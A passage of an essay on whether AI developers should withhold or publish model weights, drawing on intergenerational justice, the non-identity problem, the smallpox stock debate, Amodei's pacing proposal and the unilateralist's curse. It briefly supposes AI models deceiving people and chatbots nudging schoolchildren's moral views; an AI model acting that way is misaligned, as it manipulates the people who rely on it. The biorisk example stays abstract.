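The virus guide, which could help a biologist make a virus more contagious, is harder to judge because publishing it uses up no resource. On her list of likely violations, publication most resembles waste whose effects nobody can confidently contain in space or time. But the list also includes destroying knowledge that people need to understand natural and social systems, which might cover a company that deletes a model researchers depend on. The duty to conserve access could also favour publication.

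Brown Weiss thinks that a changed climate need not be worse for later people if the change is slow, the damage is small, and they receive the tools to adapt. A developer could follow part of this advice by paying for defences before it publishes a model's weights, though it couldn't slow their spread afterwards. She also wants to limit the constraints to serious environmental damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and allows exceptions for extremely compelling reasons other than profit. Otherwise, she warns, concern for the future could become "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change". She can therefore accept a permanent change, though she thinks permanence makes a serious loss more objectionable.

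### Caring about what outlasts us

Spiekermann gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses. The first is prudence, since people who are uncertain about the future do well to keep their options open. The second is that people have reasons to care about the survival of some goods beyond their own lives. The third is that present generations may have duties to future ones, although he thinks theories of such duties are hard to spell out.

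We can have reason to preserve goods that outlast us even if later people have no claim on us. *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations* (Davidson, 2008) discusses the philosopher David Heyd's version of this argument. People write books, protect nature and raise children partly because they want to belong to something larger than their own lives. If they expected civilisation to collapse after their deaths, they would find it harder to value what they are doing now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers infer a duty not to wilfully destroy inherited goods, or the practices that make long-term projects possible. The living would owe this duty to their predecessors and to one another, and future people would benefit from it.

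A developer therefore has another reason not to publish the virus guide, besides the deaths it might cause. Repeated epidemics could break up universities, religious communities and other institutions that people hope will outlive them. Members of a tradition can usually rebuild after a short interruption, but a permanent danger may prevent them from doing so.

The same reason sometimes counts against secrecy. Open publication is also an inherited practice, and many scientists see their work as a contribution to it. Withholding a few models would hardly destroy that practice, but laboratories might destroy it if they kept most important results to themselves for decades.

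### Rights that begin later

Some philosophers deny that future people can have rights against us, because people who don't exist can't have anything. Davidson answers with an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A man hides a bomb in a school and sets the timer for six years. When it explodes, it kills or maims five-year-olds who had not been conceived when he planted it. He has violated their rights even though they had none on the day he set the timer.

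Wolf points out in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law* that legislators can also create legal rights for future people. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology" belongs to future citizens as well as present ones, and that timber contracts threatening the country's forests were unconstitutional.

Whether people not yet born can have moral rights depends partly on what a right is. Under the will theory, a person has a right only if she can exercise it, for example by demanding or waiving its enforcement. That excludes distant generations but not someone already alive, such as a minister who takes office next year. Under the interest theory, a right protects a person's interests even if she cannot exercise it, so people not yet born can have rights.

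A release differs from the bomb because other people have to decide to misuse the model. The developer still bears some responsibility if it could foresee the misuse, and rights then affect how it should reason in two ways. Davidson illustrates one with two farmers. Alfred's well leaks and irrigates Benjamin's land for free, but smoke from Alfred's burning waste damages Benjamin's crops. Davidson argues that Alfred may not use the free water to offset the smoke damage, even if Benjamin gains overall, because Benjamin never agreed to the exchange. Likewise, a developer couldn't excuse an epidemic by pointing to scientific benefits that the victims had also received.

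The other difference concerns discounting. At a typical rate of four percent a year, having one dollar today counts for as much as preventing fifty dollars of damage a century from now. Davidson objects that Mexico is not entitled to discount the harm its air pollution does to Americans merely because they are far away and, on average, richer. He sees no reason to treat distance in time differently. His argument would also rule out much heavier discounting of harm from AI, except where the discount reflects a real chance that the model will be irrelevant by then.

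Davidson thinks people must take reasonable care to avoid harming their successors, but needn't prevent all harm. Reasonable care means preventing a risk when it is greater than the burden of the precautions. Rights therefore make a developer's duty stricter than weighing benefits against harms would, but they mainly protect people's bodies and property. They give no reason to treat the two imaginary models differently, because each kills 1,000 people.

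Any right to the options themselves would have to be modest. The encyclopedia mentions the risk that present people reduce later people's options to "an inadequate range". A right against that is plausible, but few AI releases would violate it.

### Unchecked power over the unborn

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of this theory. *Power and future people's freedom* (Beckman 2016) explains how others extend it across generations. On their view, earlier people violate later people's freedom insofar as later people are vulnerable to their capacity to interfere. People in 2080 can't sue an AI developer of 2026, bargain with it or vote for its regulation. The objection is to the power itself, so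 it could apply even to an AI release that did no harm.

Concern about holding power over later generations doesn't clearly favour caution with AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights uses its power once and then can't control who runs the model. A company that withholds them may still be deciding who can use the model decades later. However, publication can give power to other people. If it enables thousands of strangers to make a dangerous virus, they have power over everyone else, although that is power over people alive at the same time.

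Beckman criticizes the theory's broadest use. He argues that greenhouse gas emissions don't dominate future people, because being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to an earlier generation's capacity to interfere. He thinks the idea does apply, under certain conditions, to constitutions, which one generation can use to bind later ones. Most model releases seem closer to emissions. Constitutions would be a better comparison if someone used AI to enforce rules that later people could not change.

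*Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2019) finds that the idea of dominating posterity is coherent, but only with definitions that differ from those of Pettit and his fellow theorist Frank Lovett. *What's wrong with the presentist bias?* (2023) argues that democracies should include future generations only in decisions that threaten to subject them to domination.

*Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?* defends a more general concern with relations between generations, even those that never overlap, because earlier people continue to influence later ones. On this view, decisions should incorporate and protect later people's interests. A developer could take those interests seriously and still decide to publish. No generation can give up its power over its successors, so merely having that power can't be wrong.

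### The non-identity problem

Most of these grounds hold only if a release can wrong people who are not yet born. The philosopher Derek Parfit found a serious difficulty with this. He imagined a woman with an illness that would give any child she conceived now a disability. If she waited two months, she would have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait, but if she doesn't, it is hard to say whom she has harmed. The disabled child has a life worth living and would not have existed if she had waited, since she would have had a different child.

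Large policies raise the same problem because they affect which people meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. The European Commission estimates that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. A widely used AI model would also change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have been born without its release. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to see how the release made any of them worse off.

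The non-identity problem doesn't affect people who are already alive, so next year's voters can complain that a release harmed them. The problem also applies to withholding a model. If a company keeps a useful model secret for a century, most people born in the meantime would not have existed if the company had published it.

One reply is to adopt a threshold conception of harm, on which someone can harm a person by causing her to exist below some minimum condition, even if she could not have existed in a better one. Many philosophers would set the minimum at the level where people can meet their basic needs. A release that left people in constant danger from epidemics could harm them in this sense, but the release of a translation model would not, even if many of them disliked it. This definition therefore covers severe deprivation but gives later people no general claim to the options their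 ancestors had.

The threshold alone leaves out some obvious harms. Someone who steals a rich man's car harms him, even though he still has far more than he needs. Some philosophers therefore count an act as harmful if it either leaves a person below the threshold or makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On one interpretation, the complaint is stronger when both conditions hold. This could weaken the case for special caution, because a patient who dies after a developer withholds a medical model that would have saved her meets both conditions, while a person born in 2080 into a world that a release has made dangerous may meet only the first.

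Another reply holds that we have duties to whoever fits a certain description, as a teacher has duties to her students, whoever they are. Wolf's example is that rolling boulders down a mountain is wrong because it endangers anyone on the path below. Davidson's objection to this kind of argument is that students exist whether or not the teacher turns up, and would be better off if she did. The same goes for people on the path, but not for people whose existence depends on the act that supposedly wrongs them.

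The philosopher James Woodward tried to show that an act can wrong someone without making him worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still wronged him. Davidson answers that the airline could have respected Smith's right by selling him the ticket. He finds it difficult to see how anyone can violate a right that was logically impossible to respect.

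The impersonal reply compares how well people's lives go in each possible future, whoever those people are, so it doesn't need to identify a victim. Parfit imagines that we must cancel one of two medical programmes, one that treats a condition during pregnancy and one that tests women before they conceive and advises them to wait. If both prevented equally many children from being born with the condition, he thought, it would make no difference which one we cancelled. The developer of the virus guide would likewise have as much reason to avoid deaths among future people as among existing ones. But the impersonal view evaluates outcomes without giving anyone a claim, so the argument again rests on expected harm. Another difficulty is that simple versions of the view imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

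Davidson thinks that every reply he reviews is open to objection, but that the belief in duties to future people is as strong as ever. Until philosophers resolve the conflict, he wants governments to treat climate damage as a wrongful harm to future generations. The burden of proof should be on those who want to exclude a group from rules that protect everyone else. This approach is reasonable for deaths and injuries, which such rules already cover. It helps less with lost options, because the law doesn't generally protect even living people from inventions that change their choices.

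### Whether a world without a capability is something to pass on

Liberal theories of justice are meant to be neutral between ways of life. Clark (2020) explains in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice* that they therefore require us to provide only all-purpose means, such as income and basic liberties, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. Forests and rare species don't qualify, since some people have no interest in them. She imagines a "Horrible World" that has no nature, but where people meet their needs, live under just institutions and have enough options to choose from. Under standard liberal theories, leaving our successors that world would not be unjust.

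On this view, only some capabilities are worth keeping rare. Nearly everyone needs to be safe from engineered epidemics, whatever else they want, so a world in which hardly anybody can cause one is close to an all-purpose means. A world without machine translation is more like a forest, valuable to those who happen to want it. A world without face recognition is in between, because anonymity helps journalists, dissidents and people who want to be left alone but is of little use to someone who wants to be famous. This classification depends on how useful a capability's absence would be, not on whether its spread is permanent.

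Clark rejects the standard view for a reason that does make permanence important. She argues that neutrality should forbid us from making ways of life impossible, but not from letting them become unpopular. Someone who wants to live as a samurai today will look odd but can still make a sword and try, whereas nobody can watch birds in a world without them. If we destroy what a way of life depends on, we decide in advance how later people may live, which neutrality was supposed to prevent.

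Diffusion rarely makes a way of life impossible in her sense. A religious community that refuses to use AI can keep refusing after any number of releases. Diffusion is a problem for ways of life that require other people to also lack a capability, such as living as a stranger in a crowd. A law against face recognition could help, but it would depend on everyone else obeying it.

Clark also illustrates how such losses build up with a community that votes to clear one acre of its 100-acre forest for a basketball factory, and the next year another for a museum. Each decision seems fair, but nobody is likely to demolish the factory to replant the trees, so those who want to keep the forest must win every vote. Similarly, developers that withhold a capability must keep deciding not to publish it, because a single release cannot be undone.

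She recognises that her argument depends on how narrowly we describe a way of life. Present people can hardly destroy a way of life as broad as "being outside", but preserving every option as narrow as skiing on real snow at one particular resort would be an unreasonable burden. She suspects that the right description is somewhere in between but doesn't say where, so her argument can't settle whether losing anonymity in a crowd would be an injustice.

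### If every generation shapes the next

A sceptic can object that diffusion is not special, because every generation decides what the next will inherit. Parents choose a language for their children, and governments choose where to build cities. Withholding a model shapes later lives as surely as releasing it does, and can even make a way of life impossible. For example, if a tool could record and translate a dying language, but its developer withholds the tool until the last speakers have died, nobody can grow up with that language again.

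People also adjust to what they inherit. Clark notes that someone who has only known a 50-acre forest will treat that as normal. People born in 2080 may feel the same about a widely available AI capability and have no wish to be without it. Their contentment is weak evidence that they have lost nothing. The philosopher Brian Barry imagined people who were content with plastic trees and electronic birds, and thought something horrible would have happened to them.

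As the objection shows, influence alone can't be a reason for caution, but some kinds of influence leave later people freer than others. People who inherit the virus guide in a secure archive can still choose whether to publish it or keep it secret, whereas people who inherit published copies no longer have that choice. This difference is enough to prefer withholding when little else is at stake, but not when the archive's owners would never open it or when people would die because of the delay.

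The encyclopedia describes what the philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits and leaves severe harms to its successors. Developers and users receive many of the benefits of a release early, but its dangers may last much longer, so they have reason to distrust their own judgment that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Companies can also profit from withholding capabilities, so they may be equally biased when they claim to be protecting the future.

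### A reason, a burden of proof and a prohibition

A "special reason for caution" might mean only that developers should count a permanent loss of options against a release. Later people don't need to have rights for this to apply. The release only has to remove something they might have good reason to want and couldn't get back. Both someone who accepts the impersonal view and someone who cares about what outlasts her own life can count that loss. This conclusion holds despite the non-identity problem and the symmetry objection, provided that developers also count permanent losses from withholding.

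But it is a weak reason, enough to favour the hosted model over the open one when each would cause 1,000 deaths. If the hosted model would cause 1,100, choosing it would mean accepting 100 extra deaths so that later people could be free of the open one. None of the grounds for avoiding permanent loss seems strong enough to justify that.

A stronger conclusion puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model, who couldn't publish it until they had shown that it was acceptably safe. Brooks's presumption in favour of open models puts the burden on those who want to withhold them. Permanence alone isn't enough to choose between these rules, because withholding a model may also cause permanent losses, and its supporters would then have to prove their case too.

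Placing the burden of proof on the releaser is justified for a smaller class of models, those that meet three conditions. There is credible evidence that the capability could deprive people of something nearly everyone needs, such as safety from epidemics; the releaser could not reverse the damage; and withholding the model would leave most of the benefits available, for instance through a hosted version. In these cases, Davidson's argument for presuming that future people deserve ordinary protection supports asking the developer for proof. The virus guide would probably meet these conditions, but a model about which nobody knows anything alarming would not, so being quite unsure whether a release would do harm is not enough to shift the burden.

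An outright prohibition would also require that later people's claims override the benefits to everyone else, and that the release threaten those claims more seriously than withholding it would. Brown Weiss permits exceptions even for irreversible damage, and Davidson asks only for reasonable care, so neither supports a ban on every irreversible release.

Some irreversible acts should still be banned. Wolf quotes an invented proposal to draw extra energy from the sun, which would triple national income every year until 2180, when the sun would explode and end all life. The certainty of killing everyone is reason enough for any government to reject it. A ban on publishing the virus guide could be justified in the same way if the expected deaths were high enough. Permanence would increase the number of deaths, but the case for the ban wouldn't need a separate claim that later generations had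 lost options.

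## Whether later generations would decide better

A developer who doubts that later people have a strong claim to decide about a model might still leave the decision to them because they would decide better. By 2056 people will have used language models for more than thirty years, and will have seen what criminals did with them and which defences worked. They will also know their own values better than we can, however wise we are. Nobody in 2026 can find out how much people in 2080 will care about being anonymous in a crowd.

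Knowledge about technology and defences tends to build up over time, but it is less clear that people get better at judging what is worth wanting. Most people now think their ancestors were wrong about slavery, which is some evidence of progress. But every generation judges earlier ones by its own standards, so each is likely to think it has improved.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill make the most ambitious case for deferral. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. People should then take their time to work out what they really want before they try to achieve it. Ord and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to a million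 years.

Such a long wait can seem reasonable because the stakes might be so high. *For A Deep Reflection*, a defence of the idea, points out that biology and scarce resources limit what people can do today. Our descendants may have far more power, perhaps enough to settle other star systems, and a mistake about what is valuable could then affect many more lives than have been lived so far. If civilisation lasted 100 million years, a delay of 10,000 years would be only 0.01% of that time, so even a slight improvement in the final decision could justify it.

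Ord asks people to be confident enough about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, but not to wait until they are certain. The economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the whole idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord's examples of such steps, which include improving human biology genetically and letting people take on new biological forms. Some people would badly want to do these things, and to stop all of them for thousands of years, somebody would need enough power to police the whole planet. Whoever held that power might never give it up, or might use it to suppress the open disagreement that reflection needs.

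Critics also doubt that humanity could reach the long reflection. To remove nearly all existential risk, people would almost certainly have to make large, irreversible decisions about space colonisation, global government and the enhancement of human minds. According to the EA Forum entry, these are the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* also asks whether humanity can reach such a period at all.

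None of this refutes the modest idea that people should think carefully before taking an irreversible step, but it limits how useful the long reflection is to an AI developer. A company that withholds a model's weights for a century doesn't bring about a worldwide pause, because everyone else keeps changing the world. Ord is also concerned with steps that could permanently determine large parts of humanity's future, which releasing a translation model would not do. His argument applies better to systems that could entrench one group's power or values. It adds little to the case against a model that could help a biologist make a virus more contagious, because people don't need a long reflection to understand why an epidemic would be bad.

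### What has to go right

Deferring a decision improves it only if relevant knowledge arrives, it reaches the people who decide, they still have the power to choose, and their motives are no worse than ours. If each of these conditions independently has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is about 41 percent. The losses from waiting must also be bearable.

People will learn a great deal by 2056, but this will help them decide only if what they learn is relevant to the decision. Suppose a company locks away a model that predicts how chemicals affect the body, and nobody tests it. Thirty years later, the company's managers will know much more about chemistry and other models, but perhaps nothing new about this one. They will learn more about it only if somebody pays for the research.

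Secrecy can keep results from the people who need them. Williamson, the GCHQ mathematician who came to doubt his own discovery, couldn't ask outside experts about it. A company's safety staff may also be unable to consult outsiders, and outsiders who could help don't know what to ask. Over several decades, an organization may forget the results it kept secret.

A developer can leave the decision to release a capability to a later generation only while other developers can't or won't reproduce that capability. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by two months to a year. If that continues, and one developer leaves a decision to the people of 2056, in most cases other developers will make it for them before 2028.

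Greater knowledge also doesn't guarantee better motives. If a physicist in Berlin in 1925 had left the decision about a dangerous discovery to the German government of 1940, the result could have been terrible, even though physicists knew far more by then. Today's developers are hardly impartial either, since many have investors to satisfy. But to justify deferral, they need some reason beyond the passage of time to think their successors will be at least as trustworthy as they are.

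Finally, the losses from withholding a useful model grow every year, so they can become too great to accept long before the next generation takes over.

### Values that the technology shapes

People adjust to what they inherit, as in Clark's example of the shrinking forest. Children in a town where everyone wears glasses that identify strangers may find anonymity suspicious, while children in a neighbouring town that never allowed the glasses may find the glasses creepy. So a developer can't justify releasing a model by predicting that people will later be glad of it, or justify withholding it by predicting that nobody will miss it.

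It would help to look for judgments that people would make in either town, but developers don't need to wait for later generations to learn, for example, that almost nobody wants to die in an epidemic. The towns disagree about anonymity, and the later answer to that question depends partly on what people did in the meantime. Deferring a decision is therefore least informative for the questions of value where deferral seems most needed.

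AI adds a further difficulty because people may use it to do their thinking. Stocker quotes a research agenda describing how humanity might reflect on its values with the help of improved cognitive ability. If AI models provide that help, how companies trained them could influence the conclusions. Suppose most schoolchildren discuss moral questions with the same two chatbots, and both lean slightly towards one view. After a generation, the chatbots' influence could look like growing moral agreement. People who had deferred to their grandchildren's judgment would then have partly deferred to the companies that trained the chatbots.

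### If every generation waits

Each generation will know more than the one before it. If this were enough reason to defer, every generation would defer and nobody would ever decide. A developer who withheld a medical model on these grounds might as well delete it, because keeping the option to release it is useful only if somebody might eventually do so.

Endless deferral is sometimes harmless. If every generation keeps a guide to making viruses more contagious locked away, the outcome is much the same as if the first had decided never to release it. Deferral does harm when the thing locked away is useful, because each generation goes without the benefits though nobody decided the loss was worth accepting.

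If "later people will know more" were a sufficient reason to wait, every generation could leave the decision to the next. By the reasoning behind quasi-option value, waiting is justified only while the expected gain from learning exceeds the losses from delay. After that, the decision should be made.

Suppose the first year of research on a model is worth 20 because it leads to a better decision, each further year is worth half as much as the one before, and each year of delay loses 4. The first four years of research are then worth 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, so the developer should decide after three years, because the fourth would add less than the delay would lose. Over three years it gains 35 from research and loses 12 through delay, a net gain of 23. Over ten years it would gain just under 40 and lose 40, which is slightly worse than deciding at once.

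Real research rarely produces gains so steadily. Suppose a three-year trial yields nothing until it ends, when the result is worth 20. Someone who compared only the next year's gain and cost would abandon the trial immediately, though finishing it would bring a net gain of 8. People therefore have to compare gains and costs over the whole period until they expect a result. But anyone who prefers delay can then claim that the decisive result is just a few years away.

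The rule is even harder to apply to values. Researchers can estimate what a safety test might find, but nobody can say how much a future moral insight will be worth without already having some idea of what it is. The harm caused by delay may also be hard to see, since a patient who dies because a model was withheld may never have heard of the model.

### The smallpox stocks

Since the 1990s, governments have put off deciding whether to destroy the remaining stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the last natural case was in 1977. Since the mid-1980s, the only known stocks of the live virus have been in two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Destroying the stocks would be irreversible, so keeping them is like keeping a model's weights locked up rather than releasing them.

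The World Health Organization's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) gives the early deadlines for destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. An expert committee proposed the first two. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which the organization's member states vote, adopted a date but required a further decision before anyone acted on it.

| Date set in | Destruction due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
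| 1990 | 31 December 1993 | Scientists raised concerns about research and public health |
| 1994 | 30 June 1995 | WHO's Executive Board postponed its discussion |
| 1996 | 30 June 1999 | The Assembly allowed more time for research |
| 1999 | 2002 at the latest | Research was unfinished and governments feared bioterrorism |

In May 2002 the Assembly kept the stocks and set no new deadline, VOA reported. It would choose a date once research had progressed far enough for governments to agree on one.

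The delay from 1996 to 1999 was supposed to produce a broader consensus. When WHO asked its 191 member states in 1998, only 79 replied, but 74 of them favoured destruction. The experts, however, had become less united. Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, reports that all ten committee members had supported destruction at their 1994 meeting. In January 1999 five wanted it by June, two wanted it eventually, after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus. The last two argued against ruling out scientific discoveries that might become possible later, a reason that would still apply however long the decision was delayed.

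Scientists did learn from the virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that they had sequenced ten complete genomes, produced a disease resembling smallpox in monkeys, and found more than 140 additional compounds that acted against pox viruses. Some of these compounds worked against related viruses but not necessarily against variola, so researchers had a reason to test drugs on variola itself. But the research also created new reasons to continue it. While discussing the monkey experiments, WHO's advisers identified further studies that would need live virus after the 2002 deadline.

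According to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011), African countries pressed in 2006 for a new deadline for destroying the stocks, and the Assembly then ordered a full review. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) reports that the review found the stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that they should be destroyed, but again set no date.

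American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, in July 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). By then most of WHO's advisers thought that developing safer vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved, but that developing drugs still did. Russia approved another drug in 2022. WHO's *Progress reports* adds that member states credited the research with helping against mpox, a related disease with almost 125,000 confirmed cases between 2022 and 2024. It is unclear how much this help depended on keeping the stocks, since the vaccines come from a different virus.

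Waiting produced relevant knowledge, and it reached the governments that had to decide. The delay seems to have done little harm so far, since WHO's inspectors have repeatedly found the virus stocks secure, though an accident or theft could change that. But governments never settled on a list of questions whose answers would end the research, and by waiting for consensus they let a determined minority prolong it. The two laboratories that hold the virus also propose the studies that use it. New developments sometimes changed the question, as the fear of bioterrorism did in 2002. After three decades of postponement, the laboratories still hold the virus under what WHO's *Smallpox* calls "temporary retention".

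Publishing the smallpox genome made destroying the virus less of a loss to science, but also less final. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) explains that scientists sequenced the genome because they expected to destroy the virus and wanted to preserve the information first. A Russian team finished sequencing the first strain by mid-1992. By 2016 the Assembly was discussing techniques for creating the virus from public information and common laboratory procedures. Scientists had by then built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch.

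Postponement didn't cause this problem, because the first sequence was complete before the first deadline. If the laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1993, the virus would probably have been out of reach for some years, until techniques for building viruses were good enough to recreate it. Destroying the stocks today would still prevent a theft or an accident at either laboratory. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that it would also restore the moral standing of the two countries and prove that any new case was deliberate. The last claim is too strong, because a new outbreak could also start from a forgotten sample. In 2014 staff at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus.

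An AI developer that keeps a model's weights private but publishes the training method could leave its successors in a similar position. They could still decide what to do with the weights, but their decision would have less effect as other people learned to train their own models.

### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a much shorter delay. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. His proposal concerns the pace of development rather than the release of weights, and it doesn't defer to later generations, because mostly the same people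 would be deciding when the delay ended.

The condition it meets best is that relevant knowledge must arrive. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one of at least six months, because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying the risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he can now say what they would use the time to study.

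The companies would do much of the research themselves, so the knowledge would also reach the people who decide. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, which would help outsiders check the results. A government or company has little time to fall into much worse hands in two years, but the existing commercial pressures would remain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote.

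A two-year delay would do far less harm than waiting for another generation, but two years can still be too long for some patients. Amodei's own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A delay of a year or two would add less to knowledge about values. Amodei hopes it would give the public more time to deliberate, and a legislature could hold hearings and pass a law in that time. But it would be too short to learn how people who grow up with the technology feel about it.

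Whether developers would keep the power to choose depends on their competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused one and that China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. A company that slows down alone may learn what it needs to know only after others have made the decision.

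The steps that followed have been small. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, but still rejected a complete pause.

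In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these rules would delay the full automation of AI research if companies followed them throughout the period of rapid progress. In his model, the 14-day wait adds about two weeks and the longer wait about two months. Neither is close to a year, though Lifland stresses that such estimates are very uncertain.

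He also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks it would take many years to learn with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He therefore wants an international agreement. If he is right, Amodei's delay could help researchers find faults in current models but would end before they knew with high confidence how to align far more capable ones. A delay long enough for that would have to survive several changes of government in the countries that agreed to it, so it would depend much more on the motives of people who are not yet in power.

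## Who may make a choice that binds everyone after them

A single company can publish a model's weights, while slowing the whole industry, as Amodei proposes, would take the agreement of many companies and at least two governments. If ten developers hold equivalent models and nine withhold theirs, the tenth decides for all of them and for everyone who comes later. It may judge badly, and even if it judges well, it may have no right to decide for other people.

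### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten developers each have a model that could help a biologist make a virus more contagious. All of them want what is best for the world, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of publishing their model. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one release is about 0.65, even though each developer is quite cautious.

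Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for well-meaning actors to do something too often when any one of them can do it alone. In their model, each of *N* actors estimates how much good an initiative would do. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If a harmful initiative looks good to each actor with probability *p*, then

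chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This happens outside borderline cases too. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a *p* of 0.1 means the true value is about −1.3, so the harm is larger than the typical error. At a true value of −1, the mistake is about as likely as not with only four actors.

The curse comes from a selection effect. Each of the ten estimates is as likely to be too low as too high, and their average would probably be close to the truth. But the most optimistic developer is the one that acts, and the highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. So a developer that finds it is the only one that wants to publish has some evidence that it is wrong.

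The figure of 0.65 depends on the developers making independent mistakes. Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would be only 0.1. But developers that withhold a model have to keep deciding to withhold it. If all ten reconsidered once a year, with new and independent errors each time, the chance of at least one release within five years would be 0.995. Keeping a capability rare for later generations would require many more rounds of decisions than that.

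The unilateralist's curse does harm only when the release itself would be harmful. If publishing would be good, having ten possible publishers benefits the public, because any one of them can publish even if the other nine are too cautious.

### Remedies, and how they can fail

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Developers could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. That may resolve the disagreement, but sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share, and well-informed people can still disagree.

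A developer could also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the release would be worth if all the others had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, an actor on its own should go ahead on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. These figures hold only if each actor knows how many others there are and how much the true values and the errors typically vary, and also knows that the errors are independent and that everyone else is following the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably.

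Finally, developers could keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They could defer to an existing law or institution, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. If the ten developers voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour release would be about 1 in 7,000. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. AI developers would probably find such an agreement harder to reach, because they compete across several countries.

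Conformity can also give the most cautious developer a veto. A majority vote avoids this, but developers that can't organise one may wait until nobody objects. If a release would do good, and each of the ten developers has an independent 0.1 probability of objecting by mistake, the probability that at least one blocks it is 0.65. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Under their principle, actors should therefore also be slower to block something alone.

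A majority can be wrong too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that it is "not at all clear" that people would have done better overall by following their principle throughout history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, treats this as a concession that the historical record is against them. That goes too far, because Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Their example of a failure is Thomas Austin, who imported a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

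Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on without worrying much about being too optimistic, because later trials will look for side effects. Markets even rely on entrepreneurs who are mostly wrong. He thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such safeguards, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three.

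His test separates the models in this debate fairly well. Nobody conducts a further trial once the virus guide is public, so a developer should want others to agree before it publishes. If a developer is too optimistic about a translation model, people can mostly tolerate the mistake, and requiring agreement could do more harm than good.

### Ownership and free speech

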